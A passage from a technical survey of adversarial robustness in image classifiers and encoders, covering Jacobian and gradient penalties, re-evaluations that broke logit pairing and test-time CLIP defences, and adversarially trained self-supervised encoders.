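The test replaced each word with a blank symbol with a probability of up to 30%. At 30%, the plain model scored 77.9% on product reviews. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised this to 79.3%, and the penalty raised it to 79.6%. In another test, models trained on film reviews classified product reviews. The plain model scored 67.5%, dropout 71.6% and the penalty 72.0%. The dropout and penalty scores are the best from three dropout rates and four penalty strengths, so the penalty's small leads are weak evidence that it works better than dropout.

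Random word loss is noise rather than an attack, because an attacker would choose which words to remove. The penalty also applies too late in the network to stabilise the embedding h. Training can lower the penalty by scaling h up and the final layer's weights down, which leaves every prediction unchanged but makes h move further when a word changes.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, took derivatives with respect to the input itself and tested against real attacks. After ordinary training, they ran an extra phase with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of J, here the Jacobian of the class scores z. To first order, the shortest perturbation that changes a correct label y has length at least

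$$\frac{\min_{k\neq y}\,(z_y-z_k)}{\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F}$$

so a smaller Jacobian should push harmful perturbations further away, provided the gaps between scores don't shrink with it.

The main attack was DeepFool, which treats the decision boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one and repeats until the label changes. Each network's score was the average length of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's length. The penalty raised this score from 20.7% to 34.2% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 1.2% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Clean accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.4% on the digits and rose slightly on the photographs. Networks trained with the penalty also did best under FGSM. Under JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, a penalty on the loss gradient did better than this one on the digits.

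These attacks leave considerable doubt about how robust the penalised network is. FGSM takes one step along the gradient at the clean image, where the penalty acts. DeepFool finds perturbations that change the label, but shorter ones may exist. All three attacks rely on derivatives, so gradient masking could weaken them all. Jakubovitz and Giryes also measured the Jacobian norm at DeepFool's perturbed digits. In the penalised network it averaged 0.032 at clean digits and 0.055 at perturbed ones, a rise of 75%, compared with 34% for the undefended network. The penalised network's norm was still far lower than the undefended network's at both.

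The comparison with adversarial training is weaker still, because the penalty easily beat a poor version of it. When Jakubovitz and Giryes made half of each digit batch adversarial, the network became easier to fool than one with no defence (18.7% against 20.7%).

### Estimating the Jacobian norm with random projections

An exact Jacobian penalty takes one backward pass for every output of the network, or 1,000 for a classifier with 1,000 classes. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, analysed the cheaper estimate that uses a random vector v. They rescale v to length one, which brings in a factor of C, the number of outputs:

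$$\|J\|_F^2=C\;\mathbb E\big[\|J^\top v\|_2^2\big]$$

The calculation for one input has four steps:

1. Draw C standard normal numbers and divide them by their overall length to get v.
2. Compute v·z, where z is the vector of outputs.
3. Differentiate v·z with respect to the input, which gives Jᵀv in a single backward pass.
4. Multiply the squared length of Jᵀv by C and add the result, times the penalty strength, to the training loss.

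An estimate of the squared Jacobian norm from a single random projection can be far off. When J = diag(2,0,0,0), estimates range from 0 to 16 although the true value is 4, whereas J = diag(1,1,1,1) gives exactly 4 every time. Hoffman and colleagues prove that, for a network with C outputs, the variance is at most 2(C−1)/(C+2) times the square of the true value. The standard deviation is therefore at most about 1.4 times the true value, however many outputs the network has. Averaging over a batch of 100 images with similar Jacobian norms lowers this bound to about 14%. In their digit experiments, one projection per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation.

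Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on the digits and up to twice as long on a larger network. The method suits encoders well because an embedding often has hundreds of coordinates, and the error bound hardly depends on that number.

On clean data, the penalty cut the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1 on MNIST with no loss of accuracy, and from 115 to 4.0 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Hoffman and colleagues then attacked the networks with white noise, FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. On MNIST, the penalty alone outperformed adversarial training under both PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

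The comparison was again with weak adversarial training, which used FGSM perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel, whereas the PGD test allowed changes more than twelve times as large. On CIFAR-10, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave mixed results under strong PGD attacks. For some images, the Carlini–Wagner attack never fooled one CIFAR-10 network, however far it moved them. An attack with no limit on distance should always succeed eventually, so the fault was probably in the attack, which Hoffman and colleagues say they had not tuned carefully.

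They also ran a preliminary test on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The penalty helped against PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks but made no visible difference under white noise. This is odd because the Frobenius norm measures the average response to that kind of noise. They suspect that the network tolerated noise well even without the penalty.

### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

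AutoAttack appeared in 2020, after all of these experiments. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, used it to test a gradient penalty on a large modern network. They started from an observation about adversarially trained networks, which have small loss gradients at clean images even though nothing in their training penalises gradients directly. For Swin-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. They asked how much of the robustness would appear if training simply made the gradient small. Their loss is

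$$0.8\,L_{CE}(x,y)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\big\|\nabla_xL_{CE}(x,y)\big\|_1$$

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, ε = 4/255 is the budget and σ = 0.225 is the number by which preprocessing divides the pixel values. A pixel change of ε therefore reaches the network as ε/σ. The factor after 1.2 is the first-order estimate of how much an ℓ∞ attack can raise the loss. Unlike the Frobenius penalties above, it uses the norm that matches the attack. If both weights were 1, the whole expression would approximate the loss under attack. The actual weights put more emphasis on stability.

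Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B on ImageNet for 100 epochs, starting from an ordinary pretrained checkpoint. They compared it with a model adversarially trained from the same starting point, using three PGD steps and the best recipe published at the time. Accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack was as follows.

| Training of Swin-B | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
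|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the network trained with the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network, without using any perturbed images in training. The gap was 4.54 points at 4/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 0.42 at 1/255. The gaps at 2/255 and 1/255 may understate the advantage of adversarial training, because that network was trained at 4/255 and might have done better at the smaller budgets if it had been trained for them. Under a 100-step PGD attack with budgets up to 32/255, the gap widened but stayed below 10 points.

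A stronger penalty, with weights of 0.6 and 1.4, narrowed the gap. It raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

The gradient penalty takes over a third less computation than adversarial training with three PGD steps, but about 2.5 times as much as ordinary training. Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update takes two more, so adversarial training needs eight passes per batch. The gradient penalty needs five, and ordinary training needs two. On the same eight GPUs, a batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 seconds with adversarial training and 0.75 seconds with ordinary training.

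The result also held on CIFAR-10 at a test budget of 8/255. The penalised network kept 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for the adversarially trained network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list the adversarial training budget as 4/255, so training at the full test budget might have widened the gap.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers gained robustness without penalizing the size of the gradients. They trained a Swin-B to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in each image, and it kept 35.02% accuracy at 4/255. Aligning the absolute values of the gradients instead gave no robustness, because the network could meet that objective with gradients that flipped sign from pixel to pixel.

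### Why smooth activations matter

Earlier researchers tried very similar penalties, with disappointing results on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the difference to the activation function, the nonlinear curve that each unit applies to its input. The older networks mostly used ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Modern transformers use smooth curves such as GELU, which has a similar shape but a slope that changes gradually.

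To test this explanation, they took a pretrained ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and made copies with ReLU replaced by GELU or SiLU, another smooth function. The swap destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained all the versions, including the ReLU one, for three epochs. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training. The robust accuracies below are for AutoAttack at 4/255.

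| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised the penalised network's robust accuracy by 23 points but the adversarially trained network's by only one point. With ReLU, the penalised network also lost most of its clean accuracy, so the training had failed.

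The cause is how training lowers the penalty. The penalty is already a derivative of the loss with respect to the input, and gradient descent has to differentiate it again with respect to the weights. In a ReLU network, the input gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it doesn't exist, so the weight update contains no information about these jumps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not guaranteed to work on such a penalty. PGD training needs only first derivatives of the loss, so it works with either kind of activation.

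The comparison isolates the activation function well because the training recipe and starting network were otherwise the same, but it covers only one architecture at one penalty strength. A milder penalty can have some effect in a ReLU network, as Jakubovitz and Giryes found with DeepFool. Even smooth networks collapsed in training unless they used both an adaptive optimiser, such as Adam, and a small initial learning rate. Some of the early disappointing results with these penalties may therefore reflect failed training rather than a limit of computing penalties on clean inputs.

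### Checks for gradient masking

A penalty that shrinks gradients could easily produce masking. AutoAttack guards against this to some extent, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several further checks on the penalised Swin-B at 4/255:

- Doubling the number of iterations in the gradient attacks from 100 to 200 raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points.
- Adding two more attacks to the standard four raised it by 0.08 points.
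- Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, while a PGD attack on the penalised network itself left it with 54%.
- As the budget grew, accuracy under PGD fell smoothly towards zero.

In the transfer test, perturbations from a network with reliable gradients did less harm to the penalised network than its own perturbations did. They should have done more if the penalised network's gradients were misleading. Accuracy also fell only modestly between PGD (54%) and the full AutoAttack (51.58%), and an adversarially trained Swin-B showed a similar drop, from 59.25% under ten PGD steps to 56.16%.

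In the same experiments, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin-B adversarially with single-step FGSM perturbations. By epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD. This network would have looked strong under FGSM, one of the three attacks that Jakubovitz and Giryes relied on. Training with the gradient penalty did not produce this failure.

Masking is therefore unlikely to explain the 51.58%. Some doubt remains because the people who proposed the penalty also chose the attacks, and AutoAttack does not adapt to a particular defence. An attack designed by other researchers against this penalty would be a harder test.

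### The remaining gap to adversarial training

The penalised and adversarially trained networks have almost the same loss gradient norm and curvature at clean images. The ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.31 for both. Curvature, the rate at which that gradient changes, averaged 0.79 for the penalised network and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one, compared with roughly a million after ordinary training. The penalty contains no curvature term, so the lower curvature is a welcome side effect.

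Along the path of a PGD attack away from the clean image, the penalised network's gradient, curvature and loss grew faster than the other network's. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network overfits to clean images, becoming flatter at those images than around them. The theory predicts this weakness for a penalty computed only at x, but here it lowers robustness by about five points rather than eliminating it.

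If this explanation is right, computing the penalty away from the clean images should improve robustness. Computing it at images with added Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%. Computing it at PGD-perturbed images gave 56.49%, slightly more than adversarial training alone. However, that network had already been adversarially trained and was trained for only one more epoch, so most of its robustness came from the earlier training.

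### What a loss penalty leaves free in the embedding

Every robust accuracy in the Swin-B experiments measures class decisions, and a loss penalty doesn't limit embedding movement that has no effect on the training task. Write the final layer as z = We, where e is the embedding, and let p be the predicted probabilities and y the one-hot label vector. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to e is then Wᵀ(p−y), a single vector for each image. The penalty limits how far a small perturbation can move the embedding along that vector. If the embedding has 1,000 coordinates, the penalty at that image doesn't constrain movement in the 999 perpendicular directions. Images of other classes give other vectors, so training probably limits movement along most of the directions that distinguish the 1,000 labels, but not along those that encode details absent from the labels, such as the text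 on a sign.

Some stability may carry over between coordinates of the embedding, because the same layers produce them all. Accuracy under AutoAttack doesn't measure this carryover, but an untargeted attack on the embedding would.

### Penalties on the representation itself

The penalty can also be applied to the Jacobian of the embedding instead of the class scores. Jakubovitz and Giryes tested this on their digit classifier by moving the penalty to earlier layers. With the penalty on the class scores, the average perturbation DeepFool needed to change the classification was 34.2% of the image's length. This fell to 28.2% with the penalty one layer earlier and 23.2% two layers earlier, compared with 20.7% for no defence. They attribute the decline partly to the unpenalised layers at the end, whose weights can grow and undo the effect. Fixing the last layer's weights improved the result for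 the penalty one layer earlier only slightly, from 28.2% to 29.6%. Under JSMA, however, penalising the earlier layer worked better than penalising the class scores.

The experiment was also computationally demanding because the layer before the scores had 1,024 outputs instead of ten. The batch size had to be cut from 500 images to 50. The random-projection estimate would have avoided most of the extra computation.

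Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, designed a penalty specifically for encoders whose final layer a developer will later replace. Let Φ(x) be the embedding. They prove that the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes a label has length at least

$$\frac{\theta_x\,\|\Phi(x)\|_2}{\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le R}\|J_\Phi(x')\|_2}$$

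where R is an assumed limit on the size of the perturbation. The factor θ_x is the cosine of the angle between the embedding and the difference between two rows of the final layer's weights, one for the correct class and one for the wrong class. Only θ_x depends on the final layer, so pretraining can work on the rest. The denominator is the largest spectral norm of the encoder's Jacobian anywhere near x, which takes too long to compute during training. Yang and colleagues replace it in stages. They consider the Jacobian at x alone, bound its spectral norm by the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices, and then exchange the product for a sum:

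$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sigma_{\max}^2\big(W^{(l)}\big)$$

Here σ_max is the largest singular value, γ is the strength of the penalty, and the sum leaves out the last of the L layers. The final formula contains no inputs, so it penalises the weights rather than the sensitivity at any particular image. A small sum guarantees a small product, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but the product can greatly exceed the true sensitivity. Training can also lower the sum by shrinking the whole embedding, without changing the bound on the perturbation.

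Yang and colleagues tested with the Tangent Attack, which uses only the labels the network returns. It starts from a noisy copy of the image with a different label and moves back towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary. It then estimates the direction of the boundary from the labels of nearby points, finds a boundary point closer to the original, and repeats this for 40 rounds. Because the attack doesn't use gradients, masking them doesn't weaken it. However, it gets far less information than a white-box attack, and the distances it finds may be well above the true minimum.

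The benefits depended on the task. For a small digit network with a newly trained final layer, the penalty increased the average distance to a wrong label without reducing accuracy. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with labels, it did about as well as an older version that also penalises the last layer. The most relevant experiment used Barlow Twins, a method that trains an encoder without labels by matching the embeddings of two altered copies of each image. The penalty improved the distances only slightly in that experiment, mostly for images that had been very close to a boundary. It was active for only the last 100 of 1,000 epochs, which may have limited its effect.

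The transfer experiment was more encouraging. Yang and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the penalty, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 without the penalty. All the networks reached 96% accuracy, but it took substantially larger perturbations to change the labels predicted by those pretrained with the penalty. Applying a penalty during fine-tuning usually reduced robustness. These results suggest that stability learned in pretraining can persist after a change of task. They don't establish how much of it would remain under a white-box attack, and average ℓ2 distances can't be converted into robust accuracy at 4/255.

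Researchers working on variational autoencoders, whose encoders output a probability distribution over embeddings instead of one vector, found clean inputs insufficient. *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* (ICLR 2020) argues that the standard training objective does not control the encoder outside the training data, which can lead to extreme errors in the embedding. It proposes creating a perturbed point for each training example and drawing the embedding distributions of the two together. *Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020) describes the algorithm in more detail. For each example, the algorithm searches within a budget ε for the perturbation that changes the representation most, then trains the encoder to reduce that change.

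The ICLR paper reports significant gains in accuracy under attack on downstream tasks, without needing labels to train the encoder. Its method trains on worst-case perturbations, so the gains support adversarial training of encoders rather than penalties computed on clean inputs. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) also builds on adversarial training, for autoencoders that compress images and must reconstruct them accurately.

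## Defences re-tested with stronger attacks

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks that test it, and they have little reason to keep searching once those attacks fail. In a re-evaluation, other researchers use the released weights or retrain the defence from its published description, then search harder for harmful inputs. Finding such inputs refutes the robustness claim for that model, and the claim becomes more credible if the search fails. Re-evaluations have lowered several reported robust accuracies from above 70% to 5% or less, mostly by changing attack settings that the original tests left at their defaults or by correcting the gradients.

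### Three forms of logit pairing

Logits are a classifier's raw scores for each class, written z(x) for an input x. In 2018 Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed logit pairing, a family of penalties on these scores. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the difference between the scores of an image and those of a perturbed copy:

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,D\big(z(x),\,z(x+\delta^*)\big),\qquad \delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y)$$

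Here D is a distance, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and PGD approximates δ* at every update. Replacing the scores with embeddings turns the second term into a worst-case sensitivity penalty for an encoder.

The other two forms take much less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the scores of two different training images, and logit squeezing penalises the size of the scores. Both add random noise to the images. Neither penalty measures how a small perturbation changes the output. A network can lower both by shrinking its scores, which changes no decisions and leaves it just as easy to fool. Clean logit pairing would be an especially bad choice for embeddings because it directly rewards collapse.

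### Re-tests on small images

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all three forms in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained the clean-pairing and squeezing networks themselves because the methods' inventors had not released any. On MNIST, the ℓ∞ perturbation budget was 76.5/255, or 0.3 of the pixel range.

The default PGD attack took 40 steps of 2.55/255 from one starting point, so it could change a pixel by at most 102/255, less than the 153/255 width of the permitted range. Mosbach and colleagues searched over step sizes and numbers of steps, settled on 200 steps of 50/255, then repeated the attack from 10,000 random starting points. A digit counted as robust only if every run failed. The results below are for 1,000 test digits.

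| Training | Clean | PGD, default | PGD, larger steps | PGD, 10,000 starts | SPSA, one start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| Squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| Adversarial pairing, loss on clean digits | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

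The stronger attack removed nearly all the apparent robustness of clean pairing and squeezing. The adversarially trained network lost only about seven points, so the attack did not defeat every defence.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, at a budget of 16/255, the defences even ranked in the wrong order under the default attack. Squeezing came first of the eight networks with 27.0%, ahead of adversarial training with 16.0%. After 400 larger steps from each of 100 starting points, squeezing fell to 1.7%, adversarial training to 6.7%, and clean pairing from 2.8% to zero.

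### Why the first attacks missed

To see what was hindering the attacks, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss on a plane through each image, spanned by two random directions. The loss surfaces for the pairing and squeezing networks often had many local maxima, points where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but lower than at some points farther away within the budget. PGD climbs to a nearby maximum and gets stuck. Larger steps can carry it past some maxima, and new starting points lead it to different ones.

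They also recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on single digits. For some digits, only a small share of runs reached a loss high enough to guarantee a wrong label. These losses were very different from the tightly clustered ones that led Mądry and colleagues to trust PGD. If one run in a thousand succeeds, a single run misses the harmful input 99.9% of the time, 100 runs all miss it about 90% of the time, and 10,000 runs all miss it about once in 22,000 tries.

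SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is often recommended when gradients are suspect, because it uses only the values of the loss. It draws a vector v of random +1s and −1s, compares the loss on either side of the current point, and estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g=\frac{L(x+cv)-L(x-cv)}{2c}\,v$$

where c is a small number. Averaging over many draws of v, thousands per step in this experiment, makes the estimate more accurate. But SPSA then climbs the estimated slope just as PGD climbs the computed one, and it gets stuck on the same local maxima. In a single run it left squeezing with 54.1% on MNIST, a weaker result than one run of PGD with larger steps. SPSA can detect a gradient that is zero or wrong because of the way the software computes it. It is much less useful when the gradient is correct but leads to a poor maximum.

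### Adversarial pairing on larger datasets

The strongest published claim for logit pairing came from Kannan and colleagues, who reported that adversarial pairing kept 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, while adversarial training kept only 1.5%. The attack was targeted, meaning that it pushed each image towards a chosen wrong label. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released ImageNet network. When they raised the number of PGD steps in Kannan and colleagues' test code from 20 to 100, accuracy already fell significantly. Their own version of PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and the network gave 98.6% of the images the attacker's chosen label. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

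The network's loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's, with unusually low loss close to the image, so the attack needed more steps, but it still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues accepted the finding but replied that the 27.9% figure came from different, unreleased networks. The re-test shows that the released model was not robust, but the original figure remains unverified.

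The two groups tested different models, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 88.9% on MNIST. Engstrom and colleagues attacked a single ImageNet network trained with a classification loss on clean images only. Mosbach and colleagues covered three smaller datasets and also tested the version that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend, in which half of each training batch is adversarial. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Mosbach and colleagues got results closer to those of Engstrom and colleagues. The accuracy of a released network with adversarial pairing fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

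Adversarial pairing probably kept some robustness on the small datasets because it is similar to adversarial training. Its penalty pulls the scores for perturbed inputs towards the clean scores, which the classification loss keeps accurate. On CIFAR-10, adversarial pairing did better than adversarial training (10.7% against 6.7%). Its 0.9-point lead on MNIST is within the sampling error for 1,000 digits. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the gains are real robustness or more distortion of the loss surface.

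Engstrom and colleagues pointed to two departures from standard adversarial training that could explain the ImageNet failure: the classification loss ignores perturbed images, and the training perturbations are targeted. The Tiny ImageNet experiments suggest that the first matters more. With untargeted training perturbations but only clean images in the loss, adversarial pairing reached just 1.4%. When perturbed images made up half of each batch, this rose to 20.1%, compared with 17.9% for the same training without pairing. Neither paper establishes why clean images were enough on the smaller datasets. On a harder task, obstructing the short attack used in training may be easier than making the scores stable.

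### Defences added to CLIP at test time

Many recent defences of CLIP modify each submitted image or its embedding and leave the encoder's weights unchanged. Their developers commonly test them by computing the attack against undefended CLIP and then applying the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this protocol as standard and calls it white-box because the attacker knows CLIP's weights. But the attacker knows nothing about the defence, so the attack is considerably easier to withstand than a white-box attack on the whole system.

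*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) proposes a defence called test-time counterattack (TTC). Small random noise moves adversarial images less in embedding space than it moves clean ones, so a low response to noise can be a sign of an attack. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability". When TTC detects it, it uses PGD to perturb the image again and push the embedding as far as possible from where the attacker left it. Average accuracy over 16 datasets rose from 2.70% to 39.17% at a budget of 1/255, and from 0.09% to 20.63% at 4/255. The paper describes an attack that differentiates through the counterattack but reports no results for it.

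Su and Balogh (2025) ran such a test in *ATAC*, using attacks designed against TTC and against their own defence, also called ATAC. ATAC embeds five flipped or rotated copies of an image and compares each with the original's embedding. If the five differences point in nearly the same direction, ATAC treats the image as attacked and shifts its embedding a long way along their average. The more effective attack on ATAC triggers this shift by making the five differences line up, and also raises the classification loss of the shifted embedding. The attack on TTC limits how far TTC's counterattack can move the embedding.

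A third defence, CLIPure, failed because of an error in the gradient. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, "purify" an image's embedding u by repeatedly moving it towards where clean embeddings tend to lie. One version, CLIPure-Cos, does this by increasing the cosine similarity to the text "a photo of a." In simplified form, each step is

$$u\leftarrow u+\eta\,g(u),\qquad\text{with derivative}\quad I+\eta\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial u}$$

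where g is itself a gradient and η the step size. An attack has to pass through this derivative to learn how a pixel affects the final embedding. If the software treats g(u) as a constant, the second term vanishes. Suppose that term equals −1.5 along some direction. The true derivative there is −0.5, but the attack computes 1 and steps the wrong way. *TARO* (2026) restored the missing terms and ran AutoAttack again.

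| Defence | Test | Claimed accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Re-test by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPure-Cos | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.1% | 0.0% | *TARO* |
| CLIPure-Diff | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 88.0% | 0.0% | *TARO* |
| TTC | six datasets, 4/255 | 16.46% | 1.28% | Su and Balogh |
| ATAC | six datasets, 4/255 | 76.67% | 7.21% | Su and Balogh (own defence) |

The re-tests come from people who have their own defences to promote. That would be a concern if they had failed to break something, but a successful attack is easier to trust because anyone can check whether the perturbed images are within the budget. The CLIPure result is also a reason to be cautious about AutoAttack. The full version of AutoAttack includes a search without gradients, so either the original test left out that search or the search also missed most of the failure.

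Su and Balogh describe ATAC's remaining 7.21% accuracy as nontrivial. In their results, two encoders adversarially fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet average 6.8% and 7.6% on the same six datasets under an ordinary ten-step PGD attack. ATAC appeared to lead these encoders by about 70 points only because its attacker didn't know about the defence, whereas a fine-tuned encoder's defence is in the weights that the attacker uses. ATAC does keep far more clean accuracy, about 57% compared with 33% or 34%.

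In the first ATAC results, accuracy across 13 datasets was higher on attacked images (80.94%) than on clean ones (60.20%). This was a sign that the attack had failed, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged, so worst-case accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Su and Balogh suspected that an attack maximising the loss of the correct label pushes the embedding directly away from that label, so the defence can use the direction of the push to move it back. When they tested this on six datasets, accuracy rose from 81.36% to 88.74% when they increased the budget from 4/255 to 127.5/255. With a budget that large, an attacker can turn every image the same flat grey, and no classifier could do better than guess. When the attack instead maximised how far the embedding moved, without using the label, ATAC's accuracy fell to 37.51%.

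*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these defences, shows a similar pattern. Malik and colleagues re-tested several earlier methods at larger budgets, still with attacks computed against plain CLIP. TTC's accuracy fell from 32.35% at 1/255 to 5.52% at 16/255. Their own method, which uses the image's response to noise to estimate how strongly to correct the embedding, kept 58.47% at 1/255, 61.04% at 4/255 and 59.83% at 16/255, and stayed stable up to 32/255. Any perturbation allowed at a smaller budget is also allowed at a larger one, so accuracy under the strongest possible attack can't rise with the budget. Malik and colleagues attribute the rise to weak attacks being harder to detect, but an attacker with a larger budget could still use a weak attack. An attack computed with the correction included would be a more informative test of the roughly 60% accuracy.

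### Checks for a credible evaluation

These failures had different causes, and no single check would have caught them all. For an encoder, a credible evaluation includes at least the following:

- Search over step size and number of steps separately for each model. Settings that work on an ordinary network may be poor for a defended one, as the squeezing results show.
- Repeat the attack from many random starting points and inspect the spread of the final losses. If a few runs end much higher than the rest, more runs will probably find further failures. The MNIST test took up to two million gradient steps per digit, which is impractical for a large encoder, so some doubt usually remains there.
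- Add an attack that uses no gradients, preferably a random search as well as one that estimates slopes, and give it several starts too.
- Attack the whole system, including any correction at test time. Gradients have to pass through every inner optimisation step, and if the defence is random the attack should average over its random choices.
- Increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero or the level of guessing. Accuracy should never rise along the way or exceed clean accuracy. The gradient-penalised Swin-B passed this check, among others.
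- Attack the embedding itself, with both the untargeted and the targeted attack, and keep the worst result for each input.

The budget check also works for embeddings and needs no labels. With a budget of 127.5/255, an attacker can replace any image x with flat grey, so the largest embedding movement the attack finds should be at least ‖f(grey) − f(x)‖₂. If it is smaller, the search has failed. The movement found should also never shrink as the budget grows.

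Attacking the embedding matters most when other systems will reuse the encoder, as the DINOv2 results showed. *VEAttack* (2025) reports similar damage to language models that take images. An untargeted attack on the image encoder alone cut their performance by 94.5% on captioning and 75.7% on answering questions about pictures. A label-based attack can do more harm to a particular classifier. In Su and Balogh's experiments, plain CLIP kept 10.04% accuracy under the embedding attack and 0.03% under the label-based one, whereas ATAC's accuracy was lower under the embedding attack.

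## Experiments with adversarially trained image encoders

Adversarial training remained effective in the re-tests, but it needs a class label for every image, both to compute the attack and to update the network. Encoders usually learn without class labels, so researchers use a different reference, such as a second view of the same image, the output of an existing encoder, or a caption. CLIP encoders fine-tuned in these ways correctly classify roughly 20% to 40% of attacked images from datasets not used in fine-tuning, when the attack has the same perturbation budget as in training. The original CLIP classifies almost none correctly. Fine-tuning also lowers accuracy on clean images, typically by 3 to 11 percentage points at the smallest training budget.

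### Attacking an image's identity

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced robust contrastive learning, or RoCL. It builds on SimCLR, a method that trains an encoder to match two altered copies of an image among the copies of many others. A small extra network called a projector turns each embedding into a vector z of 128 numbers, and the loss compares those vectors:

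$$\ell(z;P)=-\log\frac{\sum_{p\in P}e^{\cos(z,p)/\tau}}{\sum_{p\in P}e^{\cos(z,p)/\tau}+\sum_{n}e^{\cos(z,n)/\tau}}$$

P holds the vectors that z should match, n runs over the vectors of other images in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. RoCL adds an attack to each training update:

1. Make two random views of an image by cropping, flipping and changing the colours. Call their vectors z and z′.
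2. Run PGD on the first view, within an ℓ∞ budget, to raise ℓ(z; {z′}). This moves its vector away from z′ and towards those of other images. Call the result z_adv.
3. Update the weights to lower ℓ(z; {z′, z_adv}) + λℓ(z_adv; {z′}), where λ is a constant.

The last term in step 3, weighted by λ, strongly encourages the encoder to pull the attacked view back. Suppose z has similarity 0.9 to z′ and 0 to each of 500 other images, with τ = 0.1. If the attack has succeeded and z_adv has similarity 0 to z, the first term is 0.06. Bringing z_adv back to 0.9 lowers that term only to 0.03, because one good match is enough to make the fraction large. The λ term has only one permitted match, z′, so it equals 6.2 when z_adv has similarity 0 to z′ and the other images. Like other contrastive losses, both terms also discourage collapse.

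The attack has two weaknesses as a test of the embedding. It pushes a picture of a dog towards any other image in the batch, including another dog, so some of the training effort goes into preventing confusions that wouldn't matter for classification. It also measures movement after the projector, which developers discard once training ends. If the projector is insensitive to some direction of the embedding, an attacker can move the embedding along that direction without changing the training loss.

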